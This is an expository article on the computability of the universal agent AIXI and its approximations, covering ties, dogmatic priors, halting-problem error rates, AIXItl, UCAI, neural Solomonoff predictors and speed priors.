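Exact optimality requires an extra level because actions can tie. Suppose an agent has approximations that converge to the values of actions A and B. If the values differ, the approximations eventually stay in the correct order. If the values are equal, the order may keep changing forever, so the agent may never settle on either action.

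Ties can make it impossible to compute a best action, even in a fully known environment. Suppose action A always yields a reward of 1/2, while action B's reward depends on a given program. If the program halts after k steps, B yields $1/2+2^{-k}$ if the output is 1 and $1/2-2^{-k}$ if the output is 0. If the program never halts, B yields 1/2. No computable agent picks a best action for every program, because a program could run the agent on its own text and print the output that makes the agent's choice wrong. But running the program for ten steps is enough to get within 0.001 of the best reward, because if it hasn't halted by then, the two actions' rewards differ by less than 0.0005.

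When the values are only limit computable, an agent that accepts a small loss can keep its current choice until another option's estimated value is higher by more than ε/2. The estimates converge, so the agent switches only finitely often. Leike and Hutter use a different rule, based on rounding, and note that ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

The original definition of value has a separate problem with environments that may end. In AIXI's mixture, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one, and the shortfall acts as a chance that no further percept comes. The value formula given earlier counts a future's rewards up to cycle m only if that future reaches cycle m, and m grows without limit, so in effect it counts only rewards in futures that last forever. A future that ends at cycle 5 adds nothing to the value, even if its first five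 cycles had rewards.

Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a tiny reward once, then zero reward forever. Under the original definition, α has value 0, so the agent takes β.

They repair this with a recursive definition: the value now is the next reward plus the discounted value afterwards, averaged over the possible next percepts. Summed over all future cycles, it is

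$$W^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\sum_{k\ge t}\frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{r} r\,P_k(r)$$

Here $P_k(r)$ is the probability, given the history h and the policy π, that the environment lasts until cycle k and then pays r. Each reward is now weighted by the probability of reaching the cycle in which it arrives, whatever happens later. Rewards are never negative, so adding later cycles never lowers the sum. If each $P_k(r)$ also includes the probability of the history so far, a program can approach the sum from below, and dividing by that probability gives a limit-computable value. In the original formula, a longer horizon can add new rewards and remove old ones, so the sum can go up or down, which puts the value one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

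With the original value and an infinite horizon, exact AIXI is not limit computable, at least for some universal machines, and neither is the version within ε of optimal for a small enough ε. With the recursive value, Leike and Hutter prove that exact AIXI is in $\Delta_3$ and uncomputable, which doesn't settle whether it is limit computable. In some individual environments, however, the exact optimum is not limit computable because of ties.

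### No AIXI is computable

A short proof shows that no program can act exactly as AIXI does, for any choice of universal machine. Suppose a computable policy π is optimal under the mixture ξ. We can then build an environment μ that gives reward 0 in every cycle while the agent follows π, and reward 1 in every cycle from the moment the agent first departs from π. Like Putnam's sequence, μ contains a copy of the agent.

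μ is computable, so it has some positive weight in the mixture, say 1/1000. Now let AIXI act in μ by following π:

1. It earns 0 in every cycle. A theorem of Hutter's shows that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the truth, so the estimate eventually falls below 1/1000.
2. μ has predicted every percept with certainty, so its weight is still at least 1/1000.
3. In μ, departing from π now would earn 1 in every later cycle. The value of departing is therefore at least 1/1000.

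Departing is then worth more than following π, which contradicts the assumption that π is optimal.

The proof rules out exact computation, but Leike and Hutter also find universal machines for which even a rough approximation is as hard as the halting problem. These machines give half the weight to an environment that contains a version of the open bet. After a signal that picks out the nth program, one action gives a reward of 1/2 from then on. The other gives a reward of 1 from then on if that program halts, and ends the environment if it doesn't. For a suitable lifetime, the values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so any agent within 1/9 of the optimum takes the second action exactly when the program halts.

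### The verdict depends on the universal machine

These examples use specially chosen universal machines, and the choice of machine can change the verdicts themselves. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however pointless.

For the policy "always choose A", we can build a new mixture from the ordinary mixture ξ and an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent chooses A, but gives 0 reward forever once the agent chooses anything else. If this environment has a weight of 0.5 and ξ has a weight of 0.005, the environment has about 99% of the total weight.

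While the agent keeps choosing A, its experience never changes these shares, because both parts of the mixture make the same predictions. Choosing B is worth at most 0.0099, even if ξ predicts the maximum reward for it, since ξ has only about 1% of the weight. Choosing A is worth at least the policy's value under ξ. If that value is more than 0.01, A is the only optimal action. For example, if B is worth 0.9 under ξ and the policy is worth 0.2, the agent still chooses A under the new mixture. Leike and Hutter call this mixture the dogmatic prior.

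The new mixture still gives every semicomputable environment a positive weight, and its machine can run the old machine's programs with about 7 extra bits. A rule that the two machines must be able to translate each other's programs with few extra bits would not obviously exclude the new machine. The new machine must also contain the policy and the threshold, but these can be short. Markus Müller tried to define a natural universal machine by looking at how short a program machines need to simulate one another, but the distribution he sought does not exist.

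For an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles, another choice of machine makes every policy optimal. If the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, this machine uses the first m bits of each program to decide which of the agent's actions to flip. Every string of m bits is equally likely, so the agent's actions have no effect on what it expects to see. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

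### Do data remove the dependence?

With enough data, the choice of universal machine largely stops mattering for prediction. Solomonoff's convergence theorem holds for every universal machine, and changing the machine changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. An acting agent has a harder problem, because its actions determine what data it gets. The agent AIXI learns the value of its own policy, but it may never learn the value of actions it doesn't take. If a dogmatic prior leads it to expect severe punishment for an action, it never tries that action, so it never learns that the punishment would not have come.

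Leike and Hutter apply this to sequence prediction, with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If the dogmatic policy gets every third bit right and the others wrong, AIXI follows it and averages a reward of 1/3 per bit forever, which is worse than guessing at random. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, the threat of later punishment doesn't affect it, and it learns to predict well. Bayesian agents also do well in some restricted classes of environment where they can recover from any mistake, if they become patient enough.

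Adding exploration helps, as in Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which sometimes acts to gain information instead of reward. Its average shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives a limit-computable version. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one.

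To satisfy the guarantee, BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it expects them to be very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap where no action earns any reward, because every action there is optimal.

Exploration changes the agent, but the verdict still depends on U. Even an agent that estimated every verdict perfectly could do badly if U encoded a dogmatic prior.

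### One number that settles 2,047 bets

The open bet avoids this dependence, since a given program either halts or doesn't. Its verdicts are not computable, but an agent might be right about most programs. With very little additional information, it could be right about all programs up to a given length.

There are 2,047 strings of at most 10 bits, counting the empty one. Suppose each is a program and 1,234 of them halt. An agent that knows this number can win all 2,047 open bets. It runs all the programs side by side until 1,234 have halted, then bets that the rest never will. A full list of verdicts would take 2,047 bits, but the count is between 0 and 2,047, so it fits into 11 bits, as 10011010010. Legg's predictor used the same method with a count of programs that print forever.

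Knowing only the first few bits of the number also helps. An agent that has the first six, 100110, knows that the count is at least 1,216. It waits for 1,216 programs to halt and bets "never halts" on the others. It loses 18 of the 2,047 bets, and with six correct bits it could never lose more than 31. Every further bit roughly halves the maximum number of losses. The advice has to be right, because an agent told 1,235 would wait forever for one more program to halt.

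In general, n+1 bits of advice settle the open bet for every program of at most n bits. It is impossible to do much better. According to *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013), the smallest program that answers correctly up to size n, and says "I don't know" beyond that, is itself about n bits long, give or take a constant. (This result uses programs that mark their own ends.)

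### How often an algorithm must be wrong

No fixed program contains the right advice for every length. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, work out how often it must then be wrong. They assume an optimal programming language, one in which the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than in any other language. For an algorithm A, let $\varepsilon_n(A)$ be the fraction of programs of at most n bits on which A gives a wrong answer or none. They prove that:

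- For every A, there is a δ > 0 such that $\varepsilon_n(A)\ge\delta$ for all large enough n.
- There is a single ε > 0 such that every A has $\varepsilon_n(A)\ge\varepsilon$ for infinitely many n.
- For every ε > 0, there is some A with $\varepsilon_n(A)\le\varepsilon$ for infinitely many n.

Each algorithm has its own minimum error rate on long programs. Some algorithms can do very well at certain program lengths, but their error rates return to at least the common level ε again and again as programs get longer.

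The proof uses the count from the advice example, the number $H_n$ of programs of at most n bits that halt. Describing $H_n$ takes about n bits. If a much shorter description existed, a short program could use it to find all the halting programs of at most n bits, collect their outputs, and print a string that isn't among them. This is a contradiction, because the short program would itself have at most n bits, so its output would be among those collected.

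If A errs on only a fraction $2^{-d}$ of the programs, we can run A on all of them until at most that fraction remains unanswered, then count the answers of "halts". The count differs from $H_n$ by at most about $2^{n-d}$, so about $n-d$ further bits are enough to correct it. Unless d is small, this would describe $H_n$ in about d fewer bits than the shortest possible description. The limit on d depends on the length of A, because the description has to include A. To get a level ε that applies to every algorithm, Bienvenu and colleagues consider lengths n whose binary digits begin with a code for A. A can then be read from n, so including it takes almost no extra bits.

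The algorithms that do well at some lengths have a halting rate, r, built in. The fraction of programs of length n that halt does not converge as n grows, but there is a highest level that it keeps coming close to, and r is set just below that level. The algorithm searches for lengths at which at least a fraction r of the programs halt, waits until that many have halted, and answers "never halts" for the rest. At long enough lengths of this kind, few of the remaining programs can still halt. A suitable r always exists, but there is no general method for finding it.

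The first two results still hold for algorithms that flip coins, if $\varepsilon_n(A)$ is defined as the probability of an error on a random program. However, unlike any deterministic algorithm, a randomised algorithm can have some chance of producing a complete list of answers whose error rate gets arbitrarily close to zero at some lengths.

### The error rate depends on the language

The theorem gives no value for ε, and no single value would hold for every language. An optimal language can be changed so that a program runs as before only if it is preceded by ten 0s, and every other program halts at once. The new language is still optimal, because programs are only ten bits longer. An agent that always bets on "halts" is now wrong less than 0.1% of the time. With a longer prefix, its error rate can be made as small as we like, but in an optimal language it never reaches zero.

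The choice of language matters even more if an algorithm may give no answer but must never be wrong. In some optimal languages, the halting programs of each length come first in alphabetical order, so such an algorithm can answer almost every case at infinitely many lengths. In other optimal languages, every such algorithm gives no answer on at least a fixed fraction of long programs. Bienvenu and colleagues prove this for languages into which an always-halting program can translate programs from any other language, adding at most a constant number of bits.

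In a common textbook model, almost every case of the halting problem is easy. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider Turing machines whose tape has a left end and extends infinitely to the right. A machine has n internal states and a table that determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The head starts at the left end, and if it moves left from there, it falls off the tape and the computation stops without officially halting.

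If the table is chosen at random and n is large, the machine is unlikely to return to an earlier state during its first few steps. Each new state has a fresh random instruction, so the head moves left or right with equal probability. The head has a 1 in 2 chance of falling off on the first step and an 11 in 16 chance of doing so within five. A head that keeps moving this way eventually falls off with probability 1. As n grows, the share of machines that fall off before repeating a state therefore approaches 100%. An algorithm can recognise these machines by running each one for n steps.

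This has little bearing on the programs that people care about. Hamkins and Miasnikov make a similar point about C++: most random strings don't compile, so if we counted them all as programs, almost every program would be trivial. They are also dissatisfied that their result depends on the head falling off the left end of the tape, which can't happen if the tape is infinite in both directions. Their only general result for that model is that about 13.5% of machines have no instruction to halt, so an algorithm can safely answer "never halts" for those.

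Bienvenu and colleagues described the case of the two-sided tape as open. Rybalov (2017), in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, settles a restricted version. He considers machines whose tables contain no high-numbered states near the beginning. These machines can still compute every computable function, but no algorithm correctly decides whether they halt in almost all cases, whether the tape is one-sided or two-sided. The question still appears to be open for unrestricted machines with a two-sided tape.

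### How long to wait

An agent without advice can run a program for as long as possible and bet "never halts" if the program is still running. It errs only on programs that halt later. How long must it wait to make such errors rare?

The busy beaver function BB(n) is the longest running time of any program of at most n bits that eventually halts. BB grows faster than any computable function. If a program could compute an upper bound on BB(n) for every n, it could determine which programs of at most n bits never halt by running them all for that long and seeing which were still running.

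Bienvenu and colleagues show that leaving at most $2^{n-k}$ late halters, out of about $2^{n+1}$ programs, takes about BB(k) steps for each program. The argument of the busy beaver function BB may be off by an amount that grows only logarithmically. Halving the error therefore means raising that argument by about one. If the agent waits BB(n/2) steps, about $2^{n/2}$ programs halt late, up to a constant factor. For programs of up to 100 bits, that is about $2^{50}$ out of $2^{101}$.

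No agent can follow such a schedule without advice, because it can't compute how long to wait. An agent that instead waits for a time it can compute from n, such as $2^n$ or $2^{2^n}$ steps, is one of the algorithms covered by the theorem, so for all large enough n it loses at least some fixed fraction of its bets.

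## What does the time-bounded agent AIXItl guarantee, and at what cost?

The most direct way to make AIXI computable is to limit the environments in its mixture. Suppose we keep only those whose programs are at most l bits long and need at most t steps to give a probability:

$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:k}\parallel a_{1:k})=\sum_{\nu\,:\,|\nu|\le l,\ \text{time}(\nu)\le t}2^{-|\nu|}\,\nu(e_{1:k}\parallel a_{1:k})$$

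Here |ν| is the length of the program for ν. The sum is finite, so a program can compute it, and if the true environment is within both limits, the mixture includes it. Hutter considered and rejected an agent that plans with this mixture. To choose an action, the agent still has to search AIXI's whole tree of futures. In the earlier thirty-cycle example, the search requires about $2^{60}$ evaluations of the mixture, each taking around $2^l\cdot t$ steps.

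A brute-force planner that already knew the true environment would search the same tree at t steps per evaluation. The agent takes about $2^l$ times as long as this planner, and all we can expect in return is that it outperforms planners of this kind. In chess, a brute-force planner with a reasonable time limit is a very poor player. Good chess programs skip most of the tree, and the comparison doesn't cover them. (The objection has little force for pure prediction, where the agent looks only one step ahead and there is hardly any tree to search.)

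### Selecting by proved claims

Hutter's alternative is AIXItl, which he first described in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It puts the limits on agents instead of environments. In each cycle it runs every candidate program of at most l bits for at most t steps, and acts on the best output. A candidate can use any method, so the pool can include clever chess programs as well as brute-force ones. Hutter compares the idea to monkeys at typewriters eventually producing Shakespeare, but it is hard to recognise which output is best.

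Ideally, AIXItl would compare the candidates by their values under AIXI's full mixture ξ, but no program can compute these. Each candidate p therefore has to output two things in every cycle: an action, and a number $c_k$ that serves as its claim about its own value. AIXItl considers only candidates with a proof that they are valid, which means that

$$c_k\le V^{p}_{\xi}(h)\quad\text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } h \text{ before it}$$

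Each program's claim has to be a lower bound on its expected reward because AIXItl picks the program with the highest claim. If claims could be too high, a program that always claimed the maximum would win every cycle. With lower bounds, a winning claim of 0.6 means the chosen program would earn at least 0.6 in expectation if it stayed in control.

Valid programs with good claims exist because a program can approach the best value from below. A candidate can spend i steps adding up the rewards that various plans would earn in various environments, then adopt the plan with the highest total so far and claim that total. Rewards are never negative, so counting the remaining ones could only raise the total. As i grows, the claims converge to the value of the best action. Hutter leaves out the normalising denominator because a program may not be able to approach a ratio from below.

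The full algorithm limits the length of each candidate to l, its time per cycle to t, and the length of each proof to $l_P$.

1. Go through all $2^{l_P}$ strings of $l_P$ bits, and check whether each one is a proof that some program is valid. Keep the programs with proofs.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. Change the remaining programs so that one that takes more than t steps in a cycle stops, claims 0 and outputs an arbitrary action.
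4. In each cycle, run all of them on the history so far and take the action with the highest claim.
5. Read the next percept and repeat step 4.

The programs keep their working memory between cycles, so they don't have to start over each time. They also receive the actions AIXItl took, because another program may have chosen them.

### The theorem and the bill

Hutter calls one program "effectively more or equally intelligent" than another if its claim is at least as high in every cycle, after every history. His theorem states that AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than every program within the limits l and t that has a proof of validity within the limit $l_P$. This follows almost immediately from the algorithm, since the highest of a set of claims is at least as high as each of them.

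The costs are easier to appreciate with numbers. Let l be 100 bits, t a billion steps and $l_P$ 1,000 bits:

| | Order of growth | With these limits |
|---|---|---|
| Length of AIXItl's own program | $\log(l\cdot t\cdot l_P)$ | about 47 bits, plus a constant |
| Set-up time | $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ | about $10^{307}$ steps |
| Time per cycle | $2^l\cdot t$ | about $10^{39}$ steps |

At a billion steps a second, a single cycle would take about $4\times10^{22}$ years, even though the length limits are tiny. The 100-bit limit on programs is about twelve characters of text. The 1,000-bit limit on proofs is 125 characters, which is very short for a formal proof about a program's behaviour in every possible history. Each extra bit of program length doubles the time per cycle, and each extra bit of proof length roughly doubles the set-up time. Hutter accepts the factor $2^l$ as a familiar drawback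 of methods that try every program, and expects it would be very difficult to remove without losing generality.

Hutter's example of encrypted messages shows how much AIXI's definition leaves out by ignoring computation time. In the public-key cipher RSA, anyone who can factor a certain large number can read the messages. AIXI needs only a few cycles to learn to decrypt them, because "factor the number, then decrypt" is a short program, however slowly it runs. AIXItl could do the same only after a set-up long enough to find the factors, and he grants that no practical set-up time would suffice.

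### When the best action has no proof

The theorem compares the values that candidates claim for their actions, and a candidate can choose a good action while claiming a low value for it. Suppose the agent can take the timed bet on a 60-bit program that will still be running after $2^{60}$ steps, or decline and receive a sure 0.40. Each candidate has a billion steps, far too few to run the program for $2^{60}$ steps. To keep the numbers simple, let an action's value be its payoff.

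| Candidate | Action | Value | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bet that it won't halt in time | 1 | 0 |
| Second | Bet that it will halt in time | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Decline | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first candidate uses a rule of thumb that is right about 95% of the time. A valid claim must never exceed the value, which is 0 in the other 5% of cases. Since the candidate can't distinguish those cases, it has to claim 0 every time. AIXItl therefore declines the bet and collects 0.40. Across 100 such bets, AIXItl would earn 40, while the first candidate alone would earn about 95.

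A candidate that could prove within a billion steps that the program loops could safely claim 1, and would win. Hutter allows for such candidates, which look for a proof in each cycle and claim 0 if they don't find one. He also doubts that a program could produce good actions for complex enough tasks without some process of justifying them. He concedes, though, that the justification may not translate into a provable estimate of value in any reasonable time. Many good rules of thumb, in chess and elsewhere, come with no guarantee.

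The theorem does not limit the gap between the highest claim and AIXI's true verdict. For example, since AIXItl is computable, Putnam's construction produces a sequence of bits that AIXItl predicts incorrectly at every step. If each correct prediction earned a reward, AIXItl would never receive one, while the Solomonoff predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on the same sequence.

Hutter lists two further limitations. Some valid programs have no proof of validity, or only proofs longer than $l_P$. AIXItl also chooses a program again in every cycle, so one program may have to continue a strategy that another began. He compares this to taking over a chess game from another player halfway through, which is usually very difficult. Switching programs also makes a claim less meaningful, because a program that claimed 0.6 may lose control before its plan yields reward.

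Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that the set of proved programs can be empty. Let q be a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers, and halts if it finds one. Suppose we change the universal machine so that in cycle k it first runs q for k steps, and outputs a claim of 2 if q has halted. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts, so the new machine behaves exactly like the old one.

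However, values never exceed 1, so a claim of 2 would be invalid. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that if q halts, no program is valid. A proof that even one program is valid would then prove that q never halts, and so that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof within arithmetic. On this machine AIXItl has no candidates, whatever the values of l, t and $l_P$, and its theorem is true only because it applies to no programs.

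Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow. The example shows that this can fail for some combinations of machine and formal system. Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and recommends instead running the anytime algorithm for an agent within ε of AIXI and stopping it when time runs out. This does converge, but it never gives the agent a measure of how close it is to AIXI.

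Computable agents arbitrarily close to AIXI exist. The thesis proves this with a table of AIXI's actions in the first m cycles, where m is large enough that later rewards add little to the total. With two possible percepts per cycle, a table for thirty cycles needs about a billion entries. Because the table is finite, some program contains it, but there is no general method for computing its entries.

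### Values to any number of digits

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, instead proposes an agent called UCAI, whose environments are programs in a language where every program terminates, such as a typed lambda calculus. Since no program can loop forever, UCAI needs neither a time limit nor a maximum length for these programs. The sum over environments has infinitely many terms, but the weights shrink quickly. Once the environments still to run have a total weight of a millionth, they can change an action's value by at most a millionth of the possible range of total reward.

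UCAI's values therefore come with an error bound, unlike the approximations of a limit-computable method. Katayama writes numbers in binary with the digits −1, 0 and 1 so that each digit is final. In ordinary binary, a program adding 0.01010... and 0.00101... might run forever without determining whether the first digit of the sum after the point is 0 or 1. With the extra digit, it can write 1 immediately and correct the total with a later −1 if necessary.

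Ties are still a problem, because a program comparing two equal numbers digit by digit never finishes. Katayama subtracts a tiny random amount from each environment's weight, so accidental ties have probability zero. With this change, UCAI picks an exactly optimal action with probability 1.

"More powerful" here means that UCAI covers environments of any length and any finite running time that the language can express, not that it earns more reward by a given deadline. Katayama suggests that it would often do better under a deadline, because it can ignore long programs once the short ones have settled the choice, but this argument is informal. He also describes AIXItl as limiting the programs that model the environment. In Hutter's construction, the limits apply to the candidate agents, whose claimed values refer to the full mixture. Katayama's comparison therefore applies better to the bounded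 mixture that Hutter rejected than to AIXItl.

UCAI achieves its error bound by changing the evaluator to one that considers only environments written in a language where every program terminates. Any such language leaves out some computable environments, for the same reason that no program can list all the computable predictors. Katayama thinks the loss is harmless because nothing in the real world requires an unlimited computation to finish within one cycle. An environment in UCAI's language can still simulate any Turing machine by carrying out one step per cycle.

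### Approximations that run

Working agents have had to give up much more. In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011), Joel Veness and colleagues replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees, which predict the next symbol from the last few. They also replaced the full search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures at random. Katayama notes that context trees are essentially tables, which don't generalise.

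Later proposals change what the agent predicts. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions with a mixture over policies instead of planning through a tree. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which directly predicts total future reward, rounded down to one of M levels. With 100 levels, rounding lowers the total by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes algorithms for approximating AIXI as impractical.

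Researchers have done more experimental work on the prediction half of the problem. Sampling from the Solomonoff prior is easy in principle, because its definition is a sampling procedure. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used this to train neural networks to predict each next symbol in the output of random programs. The programs were written in a simple language and ran for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. A network that achieved the lowest possible average log loss would predict exactly as a Bayesian mixture over these programs does. Most of the computation happens once, during training, instead of before every prediction.

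The team first measured how close the networks came to ideal forecasts on data from random context trees, for which a program can compute those forecasts. On sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched the ideal predictor. So did the largest LSTM, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.

For the random programs, the ideal predictor's loss could not be computed, so the networks were compared with an upper limit on it, calculated from a shortened version of the program that printed each sequence. Every network's loss was below this limit, even though the networks had no access to the program. But the limit is loose, so the ideal predictor may still do far better than the networks. The networks also did worse on the output of longer programs.

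On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs performed best. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the method of marking positions may be the cause, since the networks were never trained on positions beyond 256. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense.

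Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff prediction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that they do, and Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review evidence for a similar view. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that low prediction loss is too weak a test, because any good predictor exploits statistical regularities, whether or not it weights programs by their length.

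Compression experiments support some of this caution, since a good predictor is also a good compressor. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained small Transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or combinations of these. The networks did well at compressing the types of data they had trained on, but generally did poorly on other types. A universal predictor would need only a limited amount of data to adapt to a new type.

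### Small average errors, large rare ones

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove how far a predictor can be from the ideal when its average loss is nearly perfect. If its expected log loss exceeds that of the mixture by at most η bits in total, then its total squared error, averaged over environments by weight, exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69η. In a single environment of weight w, however, the excess can be as large as about η/w.

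The proof places the errors after an unlikely opening. Suppose an environment always prints the same sequence and has a weight of about one in a million ($2^{-20}$), and the mixture gives the opening stretch of this sequence about the same probability. The altered forecasts match the mixture's except after this opening, where they give probability one half to each of the next 10,485 bits of the sequence. This adds at most one bit of loss per forecast, but the opening has only about a one-in-a-million probability under the mixture, so the expected loss rises by about 0.01 bits. In the environment itself, the opening is certain, and the altered forecasts produce a total squared error of about 5,200, compared with at most about 14 for the exact mixture.

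Testing the predictor on random sequences from the mixture would almost never reveal the flaw. Training can reduce the danger for environments known to be important. If a family of environments makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the penalty from imperfect training, averaged over that family, is of order η/λ, however rare the family was originally. For λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, that is about 0.1. There is also a fixed penalty of order log(1/λ).

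The choice of universal machine also affects the error. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, a predictor trained with one machine's weights and tested with the other's has an average excess error of order $c+4^c\eta$. Exact predictors have $\eta=0$, which leaves only the c term, but for approximate predictors a difference of 10 bits can multiply η by about a million.

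## Does penalising slow explanations make the verdict computable?

AIXItl excludes any program that exceeds its time limit, even by one step. A speed prior keeps every program in the mixture but lowers its weight as its running time grows. This avoids the main obstacle to computing the Solomonoff prior M. In M, a program that prints the data after a trillion years counts as much as a program of the same length that prints them at once, so a program that is still running might yet add a large share. If we divide each share by the running time, a program that has run for a million steps without printing the data can add at most a millionth of its original weight. The most that unfinished programs can still add therefore shrinks at a known rate.

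### Length plus the logarithm of time

Speed priors build on a measure of complexity that Leonid Levin introduced:

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p}\{|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)\}$$

Here t(p,x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. One extra bit of program adds as much to the score as doubling the running time. A 20-bit program that takes $2^{30}$ steps (about a billion) has a score of 50, and so does a 40-bit program that takes $2^{10}$ steps (about a thousand).

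Levin used this measure for search problems, in which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, such as finding the factors of a number. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026, a new posting of a 1984 article) states that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt solves any search problem as fast as possible, up to a constant factor.

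*Algorithmic Information Theory* explains the method with two algorithms. If we don't know which is faster, we can run both at half speed and finish in at most twice the time of the faster one. Levin search does this with all programs, giving each program $p$ of length $|p|$ bits a fraction $2^{-|p|}$ of the time. If $p$ finds the solution in $t$ steps, the search finds it in about $2^{|p|}\cdot t$ steps. The factor $2^{|p|}$ doesn't depend on the problem's size, but for a 100-bit program it is about $10^{30}$, which makes the search useless in this basic form. Learning can reduce the factor. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) measures the speed-up by the information that past data provide about the solution, with each bit halving the search time.

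*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes FAST, a procedure by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that keeps the time-sharing without the search. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of at most i bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps and prints all the outputs. Phase 50 gives a 20-bit program $2^{30}$ steps and a 40-bit program $2^{10}$ steps, so both programs in the example first finish in this phase. In general, p prints x in phase i exactly when $|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)$ is at most i.

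Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before. Phase $i$ runs each of the $2^{\ell}$ programs of length $\ell$ for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, so each length takes $2^i$ steps and the whole phase takes $i\cdot 2^i$. At a billion steps a second, the first 50 phases would take about three and a half years.

### Two ways to charge for time

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative gives each phase of FAST half the weight of the one before:

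$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-|p|}$$

The inner sum runs over the programs that print x in phase i. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, rewrite this as a single sum over programs, correct up to a constant factor, and propose a simpler variant:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}\qquad\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

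Length counts twice in $S_{\text{Fast}}$. A long program is less likely to come up in a series of coin flips, and it also gets a smaller share of the time in each phase. The two programs from the example have these weights:

| Prior | 20 bits, $2^{30}$ steps | 40 bits, $2^{10}$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-40}$ |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{-50}$ |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $2^{-70}$ | $2^{-90}$ |

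Only the ratios matter for prediction. The Solomonoff prior favours the short, slow program by about a million to one, while $S_{Kt}$ gives the two programs equal weight. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ also favours the short program by about a million to one, because it penalises length twice and the second penalty cancels the penalty for time. If the short program took $2^{60}$ steps, both speed priors would favour the long, fast program, $S_{Kt}$ by about a billion to one and $S_{\text{Fast}}$ by about a thousand to one.

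Schmidhuber derived his prior from the postulate that the total probability of all data that no program can compute within t steps should be at most proportional to 1/t. Filan and colleagues prove that $S_{Kt}$ also satisfies this postulate. They also prove that much slower explanations lose influence as data accumulate. For example, if some program prints the first n bits in $n^2$ steps, the share of the weight held by programs that need at least $n^3$ steps tends to zero as n grows.

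### What the speed priors learn

Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in $n^2$ steps. If a predictor always picks the likelier next bit, each error at least halves the probability of the data so far, as with M. Under $S_{Kt}$, the first n bits have probability at least $2^{-100}/n^2$, so the predictor makes at most $100+2\log_2 n$ errors. Over a million bits, that is at most 140 errors with $S_{Kt}$, compared with 240 with $S_{\text{Fast}}$, which counts length twice, and 100 with the Solomonoff prior.

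Filan and colleagues prove that both speed priors make only logarithmically many errors on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. The timed bet's verdicts form such a sequence, but the result hardly helps an agent with a single bet on a 60-bit program. More than $10^{18}$ verdicts come before that one in the list, and the guarantee applies only to a predictor that has seen them all.

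The limit on errors also keeps rising with n, whereas the Solomonoff prior's limit is fixed. The guarantee therefore allows errors to continue forever, at an ever lower rate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a predictor with a similar guarantee that learns the sequence 1, 1, 1, ... but still forecasts one half infinitely often, at ever longer intervals.

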